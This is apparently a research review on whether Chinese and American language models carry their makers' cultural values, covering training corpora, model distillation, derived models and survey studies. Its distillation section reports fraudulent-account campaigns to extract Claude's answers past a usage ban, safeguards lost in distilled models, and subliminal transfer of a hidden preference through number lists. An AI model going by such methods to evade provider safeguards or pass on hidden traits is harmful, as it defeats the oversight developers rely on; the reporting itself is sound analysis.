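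Asian politicians have also used the contrast. In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew, who had led Singapore for three decades, and other leaders in the region argued that "Asian values" favoured order and discipline over Western ideas of freedom. The Indian economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that a continent with about 60% of the world's people has no single set of values, and that authoritarian governments were using the phrase to deflect criticism. He pointed to the Mughal emperor Akbar, who championed religious tolerance in India in the 1590s while the Inquisition was persecuting heretics in Europe. Sen argued that both continents have liberal and authoritarian traditions, and that anyone who calls only one of these traditions "Asian" is choosing between them.

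The Digital Orientalist's *Global DH vs. Area Studies* describes how nationalists can take over the call to study Asia through Asian concepts. It mentions reviewers who objected to analysing Chinese culture through "fictionality" because the concept was not Chinese.

Said's and Sen's arguments don't refute the East-West contrast, because a category can serve someone's interests and still be accurate. Refuting it would take survey evidence. But their arguments are a reason to check who chose the countries in a comparison and which of each country's traditions the researchers took as typical.

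### Who counts as Eastern in AI research

Studies of language models usually use one or two Chinese models to represent the East, as the "cultural gene" study and Segerer's did. They mostly leave out India, Japan, Indonesia and the Arab world, although at least India and the United Arab Emirates have models that researchers could have used. In the 2002 meta-analysis, China is among the Asian countries that differ most from the United States, so using it to represent the East is likely to exaggerate how far the East differs from the West.

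*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* adopts the East-West division of the older psychology. Its introduction cites work by Nisbett and others to claim that the largest gap in perception and reasoning is between Western and Eastern societies, but the study compares models with only the United States and China. Its authors suggest adding other countries and languages, including Japanese and Hindi, in future work. The comparison is sound for those two countries, but it cannot test whether the East-West gap is the largest.

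Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, pooled models by region. They tested whether a model given two contradictory statements favors the one in a particular language. They gave each model up to 25,000 words of news articles in two languages, with contradictory false statements inserted into two of the articles. An English article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, Cinderfax, while a Chinese article named John Ashwren. They asked the model for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. If the model answered Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second, it had followed the Chinese text both times.

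Of the twelve models, nine from the United States, Canada and France formed the "West" and three from mainland China formed the "East". Both groups tended to ignore information in Russian and, with the longest texts, to prefer Chinese. They differed most clearly on English. Language decided the outcome in fewer than one case in ten, but in those cases the odds that a model would choose the Chinese statement over the English one were about 4 to 1 for an eastern model and about 4 to 3 for a western one.

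Östling and Kurfalı call their division coarse and say they adopted it because they had so few models from each country. Their three Chinese models are too few to establish a trait of Chinese models, let alone Eastern ones. All three were also small, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, while the western group included GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI. They expected a difference for political as well as cultural reasons, since the Chinese government controls information more tightly. The political reason applies to mainland China and gives no grounds for predictions about Japan or India. "Chinese-made" would have described the group more accurately, and they sometimes use "PRC-trained".

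Said's "Orient" was mainly the Middle East, which these comparisons leave out. Shahid tested whether a model built there would write about the region in a less Orientalist way. She compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B-Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose training text included Arabic. Each model had 140 English conversations about subjects such as power, threats and tradition in the Middle East. Anthropic's Claude scored the conversations from 0 to 3 on seven patterns taken from Said, such as treating the region as a single whole or describing its people as passive.

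The Emirati model Falcon3 scored as more Orientalist than GPT-4, averaging 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73, and it scored higher in 104 of the 140 pairs of conversations. In 123 conversations, GPT-4 acknowledged the region's diversity but still generalised about "Middle Eastern societies".

The comparison cannot show that building a model in the Gulf makes it more Orientalist, because Falcon3 is also much smaller than GPT-4. Small models tend to write flatter and less qualified text, which the scoring penalises. Shahid says that region and size are confounded and proposes running a Western model of similar size to Falcon3, such as Llama-3-8B, through the same test. Size would be the likelier explanation if that model scored close to Falcon3, and region if it scored close to GPT-4.

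She puts more trust in a result on which the two models barely differed. Both scored about 2.5 for treating Western ideas as the neutral standard, which she attributes to Western material in their training text. The models' difference in size cannot explain their similar scores. However, Claude scored every conversation, and the only human check during the study was a review of 20 of them, so the high scores could partly reflect how readily Claude finds this pattern in any text about the Middle East.

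## Where a model's data, weights and makers come from

Shahid suspected that Western text had shaped an Emirati model. If she is right, that model does not fit the second premise, that a model's training text and makers come mostly from one culture. Checking this premise requires tracing how a model is made, starting with its training text.

It used to be easy to find out which languages an American model was trained on. OpenAI reported that about 93% of the words in the training corpus of GPT-3, its 2020 model, were English. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta reported a corpus that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. That same year, OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's training data in its report on the model.

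Chinese developers have mostly described their training data in words, without giving percentages. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* collects what five of them disclosed, sometimes from reports on earlier versions because the newer reports omit the details. The table also includes two Llama models for comparison.

| Model | Languages of the corpus | Sources of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
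| Qwen2.5 (China) | A "significant portion" in English and Chinese | Web documents, encyclopedias, books, code |
| Yi-1.5 (China) | English and Chinese | 80% Common Crawl; also encyclopedias, books, papers, code |
| InternLM3 (China) | English and Chinese web pages together make up 86% | Mainly Common Crawl for web pages; also papers, patents, books |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | "Beyond English and Chinese" | Unclear |
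| Baichuan2 (China) | Unclear | Web pages, books, papers, code |
| Llama 2 (US) | 89.7% English, 0.13% Chinese | Public text, not itemised |
| Llama 3 (US) | Over 5% in languages other than English | Public text, not itemised |

None of the five Chinese entries separates English from Chinese. InternLM's 86% could be 70% English and 16% Chinese, or the reverse, which would change the label for its training text. Newer announcements give larger numbers but still leave the split unclear. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), but the number of languages doesn't show how much of the text is in each.

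Chinese and American models share more of their data sources than the national labels suggest. Yi's developers took 80% of their corpus from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. Meta took 82% of the corpus for its first Llama model from Common Crawl or a cleaned-up portion of it. English accounts for more than 40% of the archive's pages and Chinese for about 5%, so a Chinese developer who starts there has about eight times as many English pages as Chinese ones.

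Developers can change that ratio by discarding English pages or adding Chinese text from elsewhere, and each company filters Common Crawl differently, so two corpora drawn from it can differ a good deal. Still, Chinese models have probably learned from much of the same English text as American ones. Some of the Chinese text in open training sets, which developers anywhere can use, comes from China's state media.

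### Inferring the corpus from what a model can read

Researchers who can't see a model's corpus can test which languages the model handles well. In *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?*, Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues (2024) compared six open Chinese models with Meta's Llama 3 and a model from the French company Mistral. They tested 18 languages, made up of Mandarin, five European languages, Japanese, Korean, six Southeast Asian languages and four minority languages of China, including Tibetan and Kazakh.

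Wen-Yi and colleagues first gave each model translations of the same 997 sentences and measured the probability it assigned to them. They then asked 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages in each language. The Chinese models did best in Mandarin and the European languages, including French and German, followed by Japanese and Korean, and worst in China's minority languages, including Tibetan. They were slightly better than the other two models in Mandarin, but the researchers could not otherwise clearly tell the two groups apart.

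Wen-Yi and colleagues found this puzzling because the Chinese government regulates both the languages people use in public and the training of language models. Its rules on generative AI call for diverse training data but don't mention minority languages, and the developers' reports named only English and Mandarin. They concluded that China had no consistent policy for or against language diversity in its models.

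The amount of text available in each language may explain most of the pattern, without any deliberate policy. Reading accuracy rose with the logarithm of a language's number of speakers, with a correlation of 0.84 for the Chinese models and 0.88 for the others.

Three of the same researchers published a larger study in June 2026, *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, with six Chinese and four Western models and 21 language variants. One of their measures, information parity, compares how predictable a model finds a sentence in English and in translation:

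information parity = (total surprise at the English sentence) ÷ (total surprise at its translation)

"Surprise" here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the sentence. If a model's total surprise is 60 for an English sentence, 75 for the Mandarin version and 150 for the Uyghur one, its score is 0.8 for Mandarin and 0.4 for Uyghur. A score of 0.8 means the model predicts Mandarin almost as well as English.

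This time the Chinese models had a clear lead in Mandarin. In other languages the two groups had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, with correlations across languages of 0.93 for information parity and 0.99 for reading comprehension. These figures are less striking than they look, because almost any two corpora contain a lot of English and very little Lao. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if one corpus had five times as much Chinese as the other.

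The results for minority languages are more informative, because Chinese developers should be able to get text in them more easily than Meta can. When the researchers showed the models web text from China and asked which language it was in, most recognised Tibetan and Mongolian at least three times out of four. All did badly on Kazakh in the Arabic script used in China. Most failed on Uyghur, but Llama 3, an American model, did unusually well.

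*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* attributes this to the tests developers use when hoping to gain attention abroad. DeepSeek reported R1's scores on ten English benchmarks and three Chinese ones. Alibaba tested Qwen2.5 in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but not in any of China's minority languages. The study also describes a "Mandarin-first" practice that fits the government's promotion of Mandarin. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they would need interviews and documents to learn why developers made these decisions.

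The study covered only small open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so it may not describe the largest current models or closed services such as ERNIE Bot. A reading test also cannot measure a language's share of the training text. A model trained on a trillion tokens of Mandarin will score well in Mandarin whether those tokens are a tenth of its training text or half. The Chinese models' lead in Mandarin is good evidence that Chinese developers use more or better Mandarin text than Western developers do, but not that most of their training text is Mandarin.

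### The distillation dispute

Training text can also come from another company's model. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers and picks up its way of solving problems, and often its tone and layout. If the questions concern marriage or obedience, the student can also pick up the opinions in the answers.

In 2026, US companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling US models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, according to Lawfare. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the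 companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

The largest figure, 151 million exchanges between May and July, comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories and attributes these exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic says transcripts from this campaign helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

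DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June 2026. Tian Feng told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic's September report also accuses.

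In July, US officials said that Moonshot had distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. That is too little time to train a new model of that kind from the beginning, though it might be enough for a last round of post-training. But his reply doesn't address distillation from older models. In its September report, Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and described the campaigns it uncovered as aimed at its Opus models.

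A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and saying that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The last claim has some support. In 2025, the US chip company Nvidia published models it had made by altering Meta's Llama and training it on answers from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek allows such use of R1, whereas Anthropic bans commercial use of Claude in China and says the laboratories evaded the ban by fraud.

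Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through internet addresses, account details and other records, but it has published only summaries of this evidence. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. The accused companies could respond by publishing their post-training data, but they haven't. Some Chinese laboratories probably trained on a great deal of output from American models, but how much this contributed to any one model is still unknown.

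### Do values travel with the answers?

Haslett and colleagues suggested that a student model may absorb its teacher's values through distillation. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios instead warned in an April memo that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic likewise says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer to a distilled model.

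Both could be right, because the result depends on what the laboratory asks and which answers it keeps. According to Anthropic, the campaigns mostly targeted programming, data analysis, reasoning and software tool use. A million answers about code, used to train a student model, would contain few opinions on subjects such as divorce. They would also contain few refusals if the laboratory asked the teacher model nothing it would refuse, and the laboratory can delete any refusals that do appear.

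A laboratory can even use a teacher model to instil values that the teacher's maker would not choose. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, an American model supplied the wording for a Chinese political restriction, which would not be apparent from the number of exchanges between the two companies.

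Some evidence suggests that a model can pick up another model's style or self-description. Soon after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, but V3 could also have learned the phrase from the web, which by then contained a lot of text in which ChatGPT introduced itself.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on preferences, from a controlled experiment. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model on only those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Claude's and Qwen's base models presumably differ,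 so Claude's answers about code are unlikely to pass its moral views to Qwen in this way, though answers that state those views openly still could.

The direct test for the disputed models would compare the values of two versions of Qwen, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Nobody has published such a test, and only Alibaba could easily run it.

### Models built on other models

Distillation is hard to prove from outside, but the makers of derived models often name the model they started from. SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asia by AI Singapore, a national programme. The paper *SEA-LION* describes earlier versions built on Llama and on Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the programme adopted Alibaba's Qwen3 for a new version, which was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode. That is under 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens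 that Qwen3 was already trained on.

AI Singapore relied on Alibaba even more for the next version. The model's documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, lists Qwen3.6 as the base model. Post-training consisted only of model merging and distillation, which trained the model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5. The prompts were in English and Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Tamil and Burmese. AI Singapore also used an OpenAI model to judge some of the results.

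If Anthropic is right that Claude's answers helped to train Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, this Singaporean model has an American ancestor as well as a Chinese one. But AI Singapore had finished the model by May 19, 2026, so most of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July came too late to affect it. Any influence must have come from earlier exchanges, for which Anthropic gives no number.

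In February 2025 Perplexity, a US search company, released a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. DeepSeek-R1 avoided many questions that are politically sensitive in China, or gave official answers to them. Perplexity had experts list about 300 sensitive topics, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model to answer them directly.

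A third case has little to do with culture. In March 2026, the US company Cursor, which makes a program for writing software, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor later acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| What "centric" refers to | SEA-LION v4.5 | R1 1776 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Singaporean | American | American |
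| Training text | Alibaba's undisclosed mix, then prompts in English and Southeast Asian languages with a Chinese teacher | DeepSeek's undisclosed mix, then prompts on topics censored in China | Moonshot's undisclosed mix, then training for programming |
| Values in its answers | AI Singapore tested cultural knowledge, which is not the same | Perplexity tested for censorship, not for moral values | Not established; it seldom has to express any |
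| Users and laws | Southeast Asian users | Users who want answers free of Chinese censorship | Programmers in many countries |

R1 1776 and Composer 2 are American if these models are sorted by maker, although Chinese companies pretrained both. Sorting by the origin of the base model instead makes all three Chinese, but this ignores the purpose of R1 1776. The same difficulty arises in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, which includes a Llama-based DeepSeek model in its Chinese group but leaves that model out of some comparisons because it is "a US model (Llama) fine-tuned by a Chinese organization".

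The values row has the fewest entries. A derived model may still answer as the original does on every subject its new makers didn't retrain it on. The 40,000 prompts Perplexity used to turn DeepSeek-R1 into R1 1776 were about politics, so the two models probably give much the same advice about caring for elderly parents.

### Shared designs and people

Developers in both countries also use the same methods. Nearly all build on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Yi's developers adopted Llama's architecture but trained their own parameters from scratch. In 2024 DeepSeek in turn published GRPO, a training procedure that has a model answer a question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for the group. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has since used it to train its own models.

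If two companies train the same architecture on different text, they get models with different views, so Yi's use of Llama's architecture is no reason to expect it to have American values. Training procedures are less neutral than architectures because someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, but whoever uses a published method makes that decision themselves.

Researchers may bring more cultural influence to a model than its design does. The think tank MacroPolo identified leading AI researchers from papers at a major 2022 conference. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that over half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at a US institution.

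These figures are weak evidence against the idea that American models have culturally American makers. Someone who earned a degree in Beijing at 22 may have since lived in California for twenty years, and an engineer who speeds up training has little influence on what a chatbot says about religion. The people who write the instructions for raters and choose the example answers have far more influence, but no comparable count of them exists.

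### Is post-training still local?

Defenders of national labels can grant that Chinese and American models share web pages, designs and even parameters, and still reasonably argue that each company decides in post-training how its model should behave, under its own country's laws and for its own customers. The models' shared origins would then matter little. The Qwen model that Bladon and Bent tested supports this argument, since it came to favour China only in post-training. R1 1776 also supports it, because Perplexity needed only a small set of prompts to change how a Chinese model answers political questions.

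But post-training isn't always local. CT-LLM was post-trained partly on GPT-4's answers. For the first Qwen-based SEA-LION, Tech Edition (2025) reports that Alibaba gave technical support for post-training, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and did the evaluation. For the next version, Singaporean developers chose the languages and prompts, but an Alibaba model generated the answers used in training.

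Post-training can also make models from different countries more alike. In *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, the Chinese models beat the Western ones at reading comprehension in most languages before post-training. Afterwards the two groups were about level outside Mandarin, mainly because the Western models had improved more. This result is about skill rather than values, but it is a reason to doubt that post-training always adds a national character.

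The SEA-LION family could help test whether a model's answers about values depend more on its maker or on the base model it was built from. AI Singapore has kept the same intended users while moving from American base models to Chinese ones. If it gave the same values survey to the versions built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, similar answers would suggest that the maker's choices matter more than the base model. Different answers would be harder to interpret, because AI Singapore changed its post-training along with the base. To separate the two effects, it would have to apply the same post-training to each base.

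## Whether models share the values of their makers' country

Without such an experiment, researchers can give finished models a questionnaire and compare their answers with people's. The third premise requires more than a difference between the two groups of models, since a Chinese model could be slightly more collectivist than an American one and still answer much more like Americans than like Chinese people. Several of the studies that support the premise show only that the two groups differ.

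### Studies that find a national difference

Karinshak and colleagues compared four Chinese models (two versions of ERNIE, GLM-4 and Qwen-14B) with four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini). They used GLOBE, a framework for comparing cultures based on answers from 17,370 people in 62 societies. Its nine scales include power distance, loyalty to one's family or organisation, and how far institutions encourage collective action. Because chatbots usually deny having values when asked directly, the researchers also set open-ended writing tasks and had a "jury" of language models score the results. They reported both similarities and differences between the two groups, and thought the writing tasks were the more promising way to look for cultural values. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, cite the study as evidence that Chinese models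 score higher on collectivism and American ones on individualism.

The contrast is starker in a four-page workshop paper from January 2026, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put individualist values such as "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favour relational ones such as "Harmony". They attribute this to "cultural imprinting" during pretraining and again during post-training. But the finding is only that the models differ, and answers from finished models can't show which stage of training produced the difference.

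*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (February 2026) includes a comparison with people. It used 281 statements from Kialo, a website where users argue for and against claims such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5) first judged which of Hofstede's six scales each statement was relevant to, and whether agreeing with it should raise or lower the score. Human annotators checked a sample of these judgements. The same models then set out arguments on both sides of each statement before agreeing or disagreeing with it. The American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships, which counts as rejecting unequal power, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

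In the study's main chart, the Chinese and American models differ in the same direction as Chinese and American people on all six scales. But the chart includes only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. Suppose the groups agreed on 60 of the 68 statements about power distance. The chart would show only the other eight, making the groups look much further apart than they are.

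The pattern is weaker when every relevant statement counts. These are three of the scores, on a scale from -2 to 2, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese:

| Scale | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | -0.10 | -0.52 | -0.43 | -0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Indulgence | -0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | -0.70 |

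Americans score much higher than Chinese people on indulgence, which measures how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the four models. Its answers also rejected unequal power more firmly than GPT-4.1's did. On this measure, called power distance, the two American models were 0.42 apart, while the averages for the American and Chinese models differed by less than 0.08. The individualism scores fit the idea that models share the values of their makers' country, though GPT-4.1 is only 0.02 above the Chinese models.

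The researchers concluded that, overall, the models reflect the values of their home countries, with DeepSeek as an exception. They suggested that Qwen's answers might express Confucian respect for authority and DeepSeek's a socialist belief in equality, so both would reflect Chinese culture. This is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because if Chinese culture can explain both a high and a low score for power distance, almost any score will count as Chinese.

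### Twenty models and six thousand people

Haslett and colleagues (December 2025) ran a much larger test of whether models' values are closer to those of people in their makers' country. They used ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, and ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

They used two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and respondents rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. The statements cover six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They also took 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For comparison, they had answers to the moral questionnaire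 from 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and to the World Values Survey from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

Each model answered in English and in Chinese. The system prompt described the model as Chinese, described it as American, or didn't mention nationality. The researchers ran each of these six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers.

They then standardised the ratings and calculated a measure called cosine similarity. An invented example with three items shows how this works:

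| | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.22, 0, -1.22 |
| American | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.22, -1.22, 0 |
| Chinese person | 3 | 5 | 4 | -1.22, 1.22, 0 |

To standardise a rating, subtract the respondent's own average and divide by the standard deviation of that respondent's ratings. The American's average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so a 4 for care becomes 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22. Cosine similarity then treats each list of ratings as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

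cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching ratings) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

For the model and the American, the products are 1.5, 0 and 0. Each arrow is √3 long, so the similarity is 1.5 ÷ (√3 × √3) = 0.5. For the model and the Chinese person, it is -0.5. Similarity ranges from -1 for opposite priorities to 1 for identical ones. Without standardising, the two similarities would be 0.97 and 0.94, because any two lists of positive ratings point in roughly the same direction.

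On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese respondents was on average .30 lower than their similarity to American ones. The gap was about .285 for Chinese models and .315 for American models. This difference of .03 is in the direction the premise predicts, but it is a tenth the size of the average gap. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no evidence that a model's origin affected the gap.

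Five models, including GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs. The main comparison on that survey therefore includes only eight Chinese and seven American models.

On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Part of the models' apparent American lean on this survey could therefore come from how varied the Chinese answers were. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned substantially more toward Americans than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey doesn't have this problem, because the Chinese average there was closer to Chinese people.

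The researchers removed questions in turn and recalculated the similarities to find out which ones caused the lean. On the moral questionnaire, removing the six statements about care closed about a third of the gap. Models and Americans both rated these statements highly, while Chinese people gave them average ratings. The statements about loyalty and authority brought the models closer to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the largest contributions came from the questions about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people were, and less accepting of the other two. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

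Assigning a model the respondents' nationality in a single system prompt sentence raised its similarity to them on the World Values Survey by .038, compared with .008 for having a maker from their country. Both effects were too small to cancel the models' lean towards Americans.

Haslett and colleagues suspect that standard training methods are part of the cause. Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model trained to avoid harm is likely to rate statements about care highly. If so, a Chinese company could give its model an American-looking moral profile without copying an American model or relying on American text. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Their questions left out political systems and security, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers on those subjects, so the result can't be extended to the models' political leanings.

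### Differences in the unexpected direction

*The American Ghost in the Machine* used a different questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, which Hofstede helped to write. Its 24 questions ask, for example, how important it is to have a boss one can respect. The researchers gave it to eight models 50 times each and told them to answer as an average person. They calculated a score on each of Hofstede's six scales and added up the distances from the published scores of each of six countries.

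Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest of all, at 52 points in total, compared with 87 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both DeepSeek models were further from China than from any of the other five countries. GPT-4, an American model, was the closest to China, at 121 points, but it was even closer to Iran.

The researchers concluded that a model's answers reflect its training data rather than its country of origin. The scores are evidence against an effect of origin, at least for DeepSeek, but the study did not examine training data, so they aren't evidence about its effect.

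In January 2026, Hu and colleagues used eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, some involving images, to test for differences between GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. For drawing, they compared OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with Baidu's iRAG. Each model did each task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. In one task, of a kind Talhelm and colleagues had used in China, the models paired items from sets such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Choosing the seagull and the sky counts as pairing by relationship.

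| Measure | Who scores higher among people | American model | Chinese model | Same direction as people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing by relationship | East Asians | 8.10 | 6.04 | No |
| Objects drawn in a landscape | East Asians | 11.53 | 8.10 | No |
| Objects mentioned in describing a scene | East Asians | 8.66 | 12.31 | Yes |
| Blaming a worker's lateness on the individual | Americans | 4.67 | 4.75 | No |
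| Blaming it on the group or situation | East Asians | 2.81 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Wanting to feel excited | Americans | 4.00 | 4.65 | No |

A model's origin clearly affected its answers. But of the 18 comparisons that Hu and colleagues list, only seven matched the pattern found among people, while nine went against it and two showed no difference.

Even some of the seven matches are doubtful. People who want excitement more tend to want calm less, but ERNIE rated both higher than GPT-4o did. It also gave higher ratings to both kinds of explanation for the worker's lateness, and used more words for both excited and calm feelings when describing an ideal state. Scoring higher on both measures guaranteed ERNIE one match and one mismatch with the human pattern in each of these tasks, which accounts for three of the seven matches. Three of the remaining four come from a single task, in which the image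 models drew success and failure. DALL-E 3 drew excitement more often than iRAG and calm less often.

When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally feel calm emotions, it gave the top rating in every run. They attribute this to post-training, which they think makes a model relentlessly positive and hides any cultural lean. They call the overall pattern "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from how developers build and train models and have no counterpart in any human society. The study covers only one company from each country, however, so it can't show whether ERNIE's patterns are common to Chinese models or specific to Baidu's.

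### Why the studies disagree

Results from the same model can support opposite conclusions. Qwen2.5-72B gave the most typically Chinese answers of the four models in the debate study, but it is also one of the ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues found closer to Americans. The two studies covered different topics, and a model's answers may accept unpaid internships and also rate care for others highly. The debate study also had the model argue both sides before answering, while Haslett and colleagues told it to reply with only a number.

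Such choices can have a large effect. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Each prompt named a country and either said it was the user's home, asked the model to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. The three framings had different effects. Naming a country often shifted the answers substantially, but not always towards those of its people.

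Language also complicates the debate study's group comparison, which used English for American models and Chinese for Chinese models. Haslett and colleagues questioned every model in both languages.

The choice of models matters most in small studies. If the debate study had used only DeepSeek-R1 to represent China, the Chinese side would have scored lower on power distance than the American average (-0.43 against -0.31), reversing the result. *The American Ghost in the Machine* used only DeepSeek to represent China, and Qwen might have been closer to China.

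The human data used for comparison vary just as much. Haslett and colleagues had thousands of people's answers to the same questions the models answered. The debate study had only Hofstede's national scores, which come from questions about other subjects, so nobody knows how Chinese or American people would have answered the 281 statements.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models and found that origin made little difference. All the models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. These findings fit well with the results of Haslett and colleagues. The studies that find a strong national difference tend to be small, to select the statements on which models disagree, or to lack human respondents from both countries. On the better evidence, Chinese and American models have similar survey profiles, with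 small differences that only sometimes match those between the two countries' people.

### Whether surveys written for people work on models

All of these comparisons rely on a model's survey answers measuring something stable, which researchers have often taken for granted. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes Hofstede's questionnaire as the "gold standard" of cultural studies. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) mentions criticism of the questionnaire's psychometric quality but uses it because so much earlier research depends on it.

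An August 2026 study by Nguyen and Ahmad found that noise often exceeded the differences between models. It also shows that a maker's nationality can be a poor guide to a model's position on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, was 4.8 units from the 3-billion version but only 0.8 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A study that used the largest version to represent China would have found a model much like OpenAI's, while one that used either smaller version would have found a very different model.

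Averages can also hide instability within one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions. Llama 3.1 refused every time to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused to answer the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best separate countries on the map, so safety training can remove answers that a cultural comparison needs.

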